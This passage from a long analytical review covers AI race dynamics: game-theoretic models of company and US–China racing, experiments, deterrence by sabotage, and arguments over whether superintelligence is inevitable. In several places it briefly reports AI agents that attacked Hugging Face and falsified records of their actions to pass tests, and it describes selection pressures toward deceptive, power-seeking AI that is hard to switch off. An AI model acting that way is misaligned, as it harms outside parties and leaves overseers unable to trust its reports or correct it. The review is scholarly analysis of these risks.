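Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses in advance, and neither was supported. People in the 90% group played Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict who would play it. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. When two players were level, the odds that a player who had just played Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were ahead also tended to play Unsafe less often, but this result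 barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113), so the evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weak.

One would expect copying if each developer cuts safety to match the others. But the experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival. Some participants may not have worked out that Unsafe was a bad bet. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster with superintelligence would hurt everybody.

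In a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, which can spy on one another, make agreements and break them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over nearly four years. Companies in the game usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to sustain, and deception was common.

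These are the recollections of the three people who ran the games, collected in structured interviews, and the games had no comparison group. The designers also built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is not surprising that players raced. The gap between what companies told governments and what they did is more informative, because the companies had other options.

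### Whether the market breeds uncontrollable AI

Competition might also change the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution will shape AI, because natural selection acts on any population, living or not, whose members differ, pass on their features, and spread at different rates. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers make many kinds and copy the successful ones.

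In one of Hendrycks's examples, most companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, but less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind has more options, so it will sometimes get better results, and other companies will adopt similar agents. Companies will also stop checking agents that have worked well for months, because checking costs money. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and hard to switch off, even if nobody intends this. He calls such systems "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control.

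Even a small advantage could let agents with weak constraints become the majority. Suppose they start as 1% of all agents, and businesses copy them 10% more often than the others in each product generation. After 50 generations, they would make up about 54%. But if inspectors found and withdrew 10% of them in each generation, their advantage would disappear (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99) and their share would slowly shrink.

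In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI is more like a domesticated species than a wild one, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Blind selection produces selfish animals, but dog breeders have produced meek and obedient ones by refusing to breed from dogs that bite. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army might want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they escaped human supervision and began copying themselves and competing.

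This is a good reply to the claim that competition by itself must produce selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about systems that hide their faults. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", and AI developers have the same limitation. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of what they had done, so a developer who selected for clean records could have favoured the agents that were better at lying. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to deceive its breeders in order to survive, so selection can't explain where the selfishness came from. But the agents at OpenAI were apparently only trying to pass a test. Deception can start as a way to get a good score, and selection can then spread it.

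### Pressures in the other direction

Competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. As Boudry and Friederich point out, airlines compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to wear down its standards. Regulation helped in both industries, so neither case shows what customers and courts would have achieved without it.

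Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they are on the plane. An AI company's customers care about some kinds of safety for similar reasons. They don't want an agent that deletes their files or invents figures for their accounts, and a developer that fixes these faults can charge more. But they have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect other people, and they usually can't tell whether a developer has taken them. Hugging Face, for example, suffered from OpenAI's tests but had no say in how OpenAI ran them.

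Liability can make developers pay for harm to outsiders. If an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, and a developer that had to pay in full would spend a lot to prevent it. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. And nobody could collect damages after human extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition has led AI companies to put off dealing with catastrophic risks, and cites OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI. It proposes that governments require frontier developers to carry insurance for catastrophic risks. Insurers would then demand minimum precautions, which developers would have to take before anything went wrong. This could work well for large accidents, but insurers have no past catastrophes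 of this kind on which to base their prices.

A damaged reputation punishes a careless developer faster than a lawsuit does, if somebody discovers the problem. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, where one that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose skipping safety work makes a developer one and a half times as fast as a careful rival, so that its share rises from 50% to 60%. If safety work takes time but no money, skipping it becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure is above about 17%, because 0.6 × 0.83 is roughly 0.5. If skipping it doubles the developer's speed, the chance has to be above 25%. Whistleblowers and outside investigators can therefore make safety the more profitable choice without catching every offender. But this depends on customers leaving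 when they hear the news, and they may not if every supplier has had a similar scandal.

Being first is also worth less if rivals catch up quickly. A company that spends three extra months on testing loses little if its product would have been ahead for only three months. But leads are short when rivals are close, and in *Racing to the Precipice* close rivals make the leader take risks. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.1. If coming second is nearly as good as winning, so that enmity is also 0.1, the leader takes every precaution. Short leads therefore encourage caution only if developers believe they will get another chance. A developer who expects recursive self-improvement to make the next lead permanent may risk much more for it.

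### How well the models describe today's developers

Only a few developers are serious competitors in the race to build frontier models, and they are close enough to worry about each other. They know a fair amount about their rivals' abilities, because anyone can test a public model, but less about models a company is still using only internally. This puts them somewhere between the bottom two rows of the table, where the risk is highest.

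Other assumptions fit less well. Armstrong and colleagues describe one race with one winner, whereas companies release new models every few months and can react to what the others do. They also assume that safety always slows a team down. In practice, competition encourages safety work that improves the product, such as training on human feedback, and is more of a threat to precautions that bring in no customers, such as delaying a release. Finally, they assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a developer can do damage before it wins, as OpenAI did with an unreleased research model.

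Enmity in the model means disliking a rival's success, but distrust can have the same effect. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless will expect a disaster if they win, and may cut its own precautions to beat them. It doesn't have to be greedy or hostile, and its rivals may think the same of it.

The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous each cut is, whereas real developers have to guess. Those who underestimate the danger will cut the most and so be more likely to finish first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point and cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that were trying to build artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have paid for a frontier training run, so the cost of computing power currently keeps most of the reckless ones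 out of the race, but it doesn't stop a reckless developer who can afford it.

Removing competition wouldn't remove all the pressure to take risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the effect of competition from two other reasons developers take risks: they discount the future, and much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A company with no rivals would have more time for testing, but it would still earn money sooner by releasing sooner, and everyone else would still bear most of the risk.

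## When rival states would race and when they would stop

Companies that all want to slow down can ask their government to impose the same limits on them all, but governments have no higher authority to ask. Partly for that reason, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, was more hopeful in March 2026 about regulation within one country than about restraint between the United States and China.

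People often describe the contest between those two states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, neither state can rely on the other's promise to stop unless somebody can enforce it. The main alternative is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a rabbit alone, and then the other gets nothing. Each hunter wants to cooperate only if the other will, so the obstacle is a lack of trust.

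### The case for racing

The best-known case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this view but set out its assumptions. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, is feasible soon. It also assumes that a state with sole control of AGI can dominate its rivals, that a country's security and prosperity depend heavily on which state gains that control, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

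Supporters of racing add that the benefits of AGI would arrive earlier, and that researchers need powerful systems to learn how to control them. They also argue that a country couldn't start building a superintelligence after a rival had used one to disarm it, whereas it can answer a nuclear attack with its own missiles. The 2026 post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who concludes that there is no way to pause.

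The most persuasive reason to race may be safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, so a careful country might race now to have time for testing later. Carlsmith calls using a lead this way "burning a lead". He points out that the extra time can last only as long as the lead, which may be very short if everyone is racing, including the countries that want a lead for the same purpose.

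### A worked example

In Carlsmith's example with two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The values and calculations that follow are not his. A world under your country's order counts as 1, one under the rival's as 0, a shared one as 0.5, and extinction as −*x*. The calculations assume that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

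| Your expected value | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.45 − 0.1*x* | −0.6*x* |
| You rush | 0.5 − 0.5*x* | 0.25 − 0.55*x* |

If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back too whenever *x* is above 0.125. If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing for any positive *x*. If the rival sees its own position the same way, the game is a stag hunt when both leaders think extinction is even modestly worse than the other side's victory. It is a prisoner's dilemma only when they think living under the rival would be about as bad as everyone dying.

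The table also shows how much trust a state needs before holding back. If extinction is as bad as victory is good (*x* = 1), a state should hold back once it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. The threshold falls to 16% if extinction is ten times as bad and rises to 65% if it is half as bad.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general rule. Suppose a world in which nobody builds superintelligence has a value of 0, victory has a value of *W*, and doom has a value of −*D*. Building alone is then a mistake if the chance of doom is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This cut-off is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on how terrible it would be to lose, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building anything, but fear of losing does increase the trust that each side needs. One reader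 objected that leaders might value victory very highly for personal reasons, since a superintelligence might save them from dying of old age.

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article in Time, Grace argued that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

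The table assumes that only the first superintelligence matters, so rushing after a rival who is already rushing adds no danger. But Carlsmith notes that two projects might fail in different ways. If both countries finished, and either system could kill everyone independently of the other, the risk would be 80% (1 − 0.5 × 0.4). Rushing against a rushing rival would then be worth 0.1 − 0.8*x*, and holding back would be worth −0.6*x*. Once *x* was above 0.5, a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, so it would not need to trust its rival.

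### Unequal rivals

In Carlsmith's example, the two countries are equally likely to win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one be ahead. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. They describe the contest with five quantities:

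- Δ is the capability gap, meaning how far the leader is ahead of the laggard.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states pay whoever built it.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins.
- *s* is safety, the chance that the winner's system causes no catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

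The 15% risk for a racing state is their estimate from surveys of researchers about AI in general, not about a race between states.

The leader's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy is *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the constant 2.718. The advantage a state gets from racing against one that pauses depends on *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. Comparing each state's expected payoffs gives four thresholds, and a state pauses when *C* is at least as high as the relevant one:

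| | If the other state pauses | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 |
| Laggard | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1 | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1 |

Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both states race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, each state will pause only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races for a chance to win.

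For equal rivals, *P* is one half. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, *B* is 0.75, the lower threshold is 3.52 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.76, and the upper one is 6.33 × 0.5 − 1 = 2.16. The same formulas give the other rows here:

| Situation (*s* = 0.85) | Both race | Depends on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | never | above 2.16 |
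| Equal rivals, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, *W* = 0.5, σ = 0.2 | never | 0 to 0.58 | never | above 0.58 |
| Leader wins 73% of even contests, *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.70 | never | 0.70 to 1.57 | above 1.57 |

When *W* is 1, *C* is on the same scale as *x* in the previous example. A government that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good would pause in every row, even if its rival raced. Halving the winner's advantage makes states much more willing to pause, because losing the race without a catastrophe is then tolerable. A clear lead also lowers the point at which both states pause, but over part of the range the leader is cautious while the state behind it is reckless.

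The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because a state that "pauses" in this model stays in the race with full precautions and can still win. Against an equal rival that races, it wins 32% of the time when σ is 0.2 and 18% of the time when σ is 0.1, and in those cases everyone is safe. A state that really halted would never win, and if its rival raced, it would face the same 15% risk of catastrophe from the rival's system as if it had raced too. It would therefore always do better to race against a racing rival. The model can support a true moratorium between states that trust each other, but it can't support stopping alone unless a second racer adds to the danger.

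Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubts favour a pause. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck decides the race. A larger role for luck can still encourage restraint, because racing then improves a state's chances less, but doubts about feasibility would need a separate calculation.

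### What a victory would be worth

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, reduce the question to one comparison. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both pay *c* if either accelerated. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability *q*, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

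(0.5 − *q*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and *q* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.2 × 60 = 12, so a shared cost above 12 is enough for a stag hunt. If coming second were worth 80, a cost above 4 would be enough.

The case for racing therefore depends on the gap between first and second place, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the gap would be as large as supporters expect. A country whose AI was at "level 30" might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is hard to build when rivals can steal the finished model, and observers generally rate AI companies' security against theft at 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. Earlier general-purpose technologies also took a long time to turn into military power. These reasons for doubt are not conclusive, because AI that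 speeds up AI research could quickly widen a small lead.

They illustrate their argument by adjusting the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. At first, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the added dangers, and the lone racer's from 4 to 3 because victory may not bring domination. A country whose rival holds back then gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so on these numbers racing never leaves it worse off. They warn against reading much into the exact figures. Their argument is stronger when combined with their further claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, since a country whose rival follows its lead gets 3 for restraint and only 1 for racing.

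*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), by contrast, accepts that superintelligence would bring military dominance and argues that this makes racing self-defeating. A system that could neutralise another country's nuclear weapons would give that country a reason to attack before the system was finished. It would also be especially hard to control, because only a very sudden jump in ability could produce such an advantage before others caught up. And the company or agency that controlled it would be as dominant at home as abroad, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

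This is a good answer to anyone who wants to race because victory would be total, but it doesn't show that restraint would be easy. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the American government thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. With those values, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman say later that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be enough, because both sides have so much to lose from a race. That is right for governments that expect a race to be very dangerous, but not for the government in this example.

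A country can also try to narrow the gap between first and second place. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than aim to win the race or restrict its pace. Such defences could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by reducing *A* − *B*, although that isn't why Frelinger and Mueller recommend them.

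### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could restrain a race. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each major power could use covert sabotage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres to disable any rival project that threatened to dominate it. Nobody would gain by starting such a project, because the others would disable it. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, as nuclear deterrence did in the Cold War, and not calling for attacks.

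Deterrence of this kind requires much less trust than a stag hunt, because it removes the advantage of racing alone. But it is harder to keep stable than nuclear deterrence. A country can wait to retaliate until missiles are on their way, but it would have to sabotage a superintelligence before anyone finished it, which would mean judging how advanced a rival's secret project was. It might start a war over an ordinary data centre if it acted too early, and it would lose its chance to sabotage the project if it waited too long.

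Carlsmith finds the scheme "dangerously unstable", partly because it depends on nobody developing good defences against sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more willing to consider it, but expect it to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. Researchers could keep improving algorithms and chips, and eventually a dangerous project might not need a large data centre that others could attack.

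Fear of a rival's breakthrough could also start a war even if no breakthrough ever happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe they are stronger. The paper cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, the winner's advantage is smaller than Aschenbrenner thinks, but a government that disagreed with Fearon might still strike first in a crisis.

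### Longer games and more players

Each state in these calculations chooses only once. Real governments can watch each other for years and change course, which can help or hurt.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries meanwhile earn money from the AI they already have. Suppose that a country gains 12 by accelerating alone, as in the earlier example, and that the shared cost is 20. In a single choice, a country that accelerated against a restrained rival would lose 8. Now suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, so that on average nine rounds pass without it, and that the faster country earns 1 extra in each of them. The extra income averages 9 in total, which is more than the 8 the country expects to lose. Ordinary profits can therefore lead countries in a stag hunt to race even if both consider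 the final step too dangerous.

The threat of retaliation can discourage countries from racing. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation can last if each country responds to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently, provided that AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries do better with steady progress than in a mutual race. The threat is useless if the other country doesn't notice the acceleration.

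Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, think their results about racing firms might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model can change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Firms race when the risk is low and stop when it is high. At risks in between, they can either race or pace themselves, with the leader waiting for safety research or its rival to catch up. Faster safety research favours pacing, but even research that almost keeps up with full-speed development doesn't rule out a race.

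Firms that care only about profit benefit from pacing only if the risk of disaster is high. Suppose that a mutual race would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, that safety research advances half as fast as AI can, and that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Both firms are then better off pacing only if the risk is more than 10% a year. That figure comes from putting illustrative numbers into Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, in which a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster. Governments that also cared about their citizens' lives should be willing to slow down at a much lower risk. Root (2026) likewise finds, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that risks that accumulate could create conditions for cooperation.

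More players make trust harder. If one defector can restart the race, and each of five other countries independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is 59%. With ten other countries, it is 35%. Roussel and colleagues consider two players a reasonable simplification for now. They are less comfortable treating each state as a single player. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a visible lead now to a safer world later.

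### What Washington and Beijing believe

The hopeful results all require both governments to believe in the danger. Suppose one of them thinks rushing carries a 5% risk of extinction and holding back carries a 1% risk. With the values used for Carlsmith's example, it will rush against a restrained rival unless it considers extinction more than eleven times as bad as victory is good. A government that sees no danger at all will rush in every version. Carlsmith adds that such a government wouldn't even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Its worried rival, knowing this, may decide it has to rush too.

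The US government has repeatedly described AI as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's claim in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These statements are good evidence that the government wants to be ahead, but they are weak evidence that it has considered the risk of extinction and accepted it. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought that the dominant aim in American politics was a general technological lead, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. Some of the talk about a race is lobbying. OpenAI, for example, has argued that copyright rules would weaken the United States against China.

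There is little evidence that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investments supported the idea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reached a similar judgment in October 2026. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may care more about putting AI to wide use than about building the most advanced models. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, but one company's plan doesn't show whether the state shares the goal. President Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author is unsure how much weight to give the remark.

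Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite AI researchers' open letters of 2023, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. But polls and letters don't show what leaders believe, and the American action plan came after the declaration. The two governments did agree in September 2026 to hold talks on AI, which would give each a chance to find out what the other believes.

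Rival states' beliefs about each other matter as much as their beliefs about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no state is in that situation. They worry that racing by the US would persuade China to race too. In Carlsmith's example with *x* = 1, an American leader who thought China was 60% likely to hold back should also hold back, while one who thought it was 30% likely should rush, even if the two leaders agreed about everything else.

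## Whether the technology will be built no matter who abstains

Calculations about when states should race or stop assume that their leaders have a choice, but many people think they don't. *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a September 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, argues that American laboratories must keep working to prepare people for capabilities that are "coming whether we like them or not".

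### Four meanings of "inevitable"

People who call superintelligence inevitable may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will build it soon, that it will take the form companies are working towards now, or that no decision by anyone could prevent it. They often give evidence for the first claim and then draw conclusions about the other three.

If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody builds superintelligence, the chance that it is built within 200 years is 98%, which most people would call inevitable, but the chance within ten years is 18%. If a treaty halves the yearly chance to 1%, superintelligence is still 87% likely within 200 years, but the chance that it arrives within a century falls from 87% to 63%. So superintelligence can be nearly certain in the long run even though people's decisions make a large difference to everyone now alive.

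The most careful argument that the technology will eventually be built comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which piles grow first, but the whole box fills up if you keep pouring.

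Bostrom explains how the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however much effort people put in. Or people might never develop a technology they could have, even though research in general continues. A lasting ban on superintelligence would aim for the second outcome, so anyone who uses the conjecture to argue that the ban would fail is assuming the conclusion.

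Bostrom notes that even if the conjecture is true, the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, and that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. People can still work on methods for controlling superintelligence before they work on superintelligence itself. The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular machines, so people who want to cure a disease might do it with an autonomous agent or with narrow tools and human scientists.

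### Competition as the engine

Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that competition would keep people developing new technology, a motive that Bostrom's conjecture leaves out. He thought that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that no ban would hold. He also argued that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous version.

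Vinge's example of universal fear is a poor one for his argument, because states that all fear superintelligence are the most likely to stop together. His argument works better for the profitable steps toward superintelligence. He was also less fatalistic than people who quote him suggest. He allowed that computer hardware might level off and that the singularity might never happen, and he wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions even if we can't stop what follows.

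Scholars of technology have turned this idea into a general theory called military–economic adaptationism. A society that refuses a powerful technology risks conquest or poverty, so the societies that survive tend to be the ones that adopted it. On this theory, people can have a lot of freedom in how they use a technology in one town or one decade, but competition leaves them much less over centuries and continents.

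There is some evidence that competition pushes states to adopt new technologies. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that states do so partly to avoid attack or coercion by other states, and that how much states compete depends on the structure of the international system. If they are right, the pressure is real but varies, and governments can raise or lower it.

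States also respond to the same pressure in different ways. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan modernised its government in the nineteenth century while Qing China failed to, even though foreign powers threatened both. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that China suffered heavily for this failure and modernised later. But because the delay lasted decades, this reply supports only the claim that states adapt eventually, not that they adapt soon.

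The theory also applies less well to a superintelligence that would destroy or disempower its makers. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compares such a system to a machine for spreading caviar on roads, which nobody builds because nobody would gain from it. She accepts that people might still build a fatal AI by mistake, or because they expect the harm to come much later than the benefits. Both possibilities are serious, but they depend on what people believe, which can change.

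### What simultaneous discovery shows

The boldest recent case for inevitability includes all four claims. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote *The future of AI is already written* on behalf of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

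Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that several people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of making aluminium without knowing of each other. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that multiple discovery was normal in science and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

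This is good evidence that a technology rarely depends on a single inventor. Without Hall, we would still have cheap aluminium. But it isn't evidence that society as a whole couldn't have rejected a technology, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult.

Suppose five laboratories each have a 50% chance of building the same machine within ten years, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and if one laboratory drops out it is still 94%. But if a law, a shortage of money or a change of opinion cuts every laboratory's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 41%. Multiple discovery shows that removing one laboratory makes little difference, but it is almost no evidence about the effect of decisions that apply to all of them.

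Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, monumental stone buildings and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. He also mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC that calculated the movements of the heavens. Even if that kind of machinery was inevitable, about 1,500 years passed before anyone built anything as complex again, in the fourteenth century AD at the earliest.

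Much shorter gaps can matter too. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. There was no ban on developing penicillin, and the need was enormous, since bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

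Unlike penicillin in 1930, AI in 2026 is receiving hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. This suggests that when money and talent are plentiful, people invent things soon after they become possible. It doesn't show that money and talent will stay plentiful whatever voters and governments do.

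### Bans, substitutes and different paths

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restrained some technologies, but they think such efforts fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military benefits that nothing else can provide. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it. They also argue that one generation without human cloning proves little, because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage.

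Drago objects that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because whenever people refrain from building something, a believer can say that it can't have offered a decisive advantage. The objection is right if people judge the advantage only afterwards, but they can also judge it beforehand. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that AI able to do most jobs would be worth a great deal. The narrower theory is therefore testable. It makes the worrying prediction that AI that automates work will be built, though it doesn't necessarily predict the same for a superintelligence that nobody can control.

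Even people who think a ban can't work forever usually accept that it can work for a while. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants* that prohibitions only postpone technologies. Barnett and colleagues grant that delaying a transformative technology may be possible. On this view, somebody will build the technology eventually, but people have some control over when.

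Kelly also thought people could choose the details, and in a later book he wrote that telephones were inevitable but the iPhone wasn't. That choice matters because the dangers of a superintelligence depend on its design. Barnett and colleagues disagree about AI. They expect autonomous agents to outcompete tools that assist people, because a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

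Their example shows why agents would be profitable, but profits also depend on what people have already invested in, which economists call path dependence. Solar and wind power were too expensive to compete with coal for a long time, but governments subsidised them, manufacturers got better at making them, and Drago points out that they now compete on cost. He hopes for something similar with AI that helps workers rather than replacing them, since workers would pay a lot to stay employable. But he worries that the opportunity may not last, because people who have already lost their jobs to AI can't buy much. Neither side is neutral, since Drago co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, and believes in this alternative, just as Mechanize believes in automation.

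Other critics accept part of the determinist case. *Human agency at stake* agrees that automation is inevitable but argues that technology can develop along diverging paths, so powerful people's choices still have a lot of influence. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit argues that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating, though he admits that it isn't very coordinated now. This improvement is uncertain, but a prediction about what people will do "regardless" has to assume that it won't happen.

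### A forecast that affects itself

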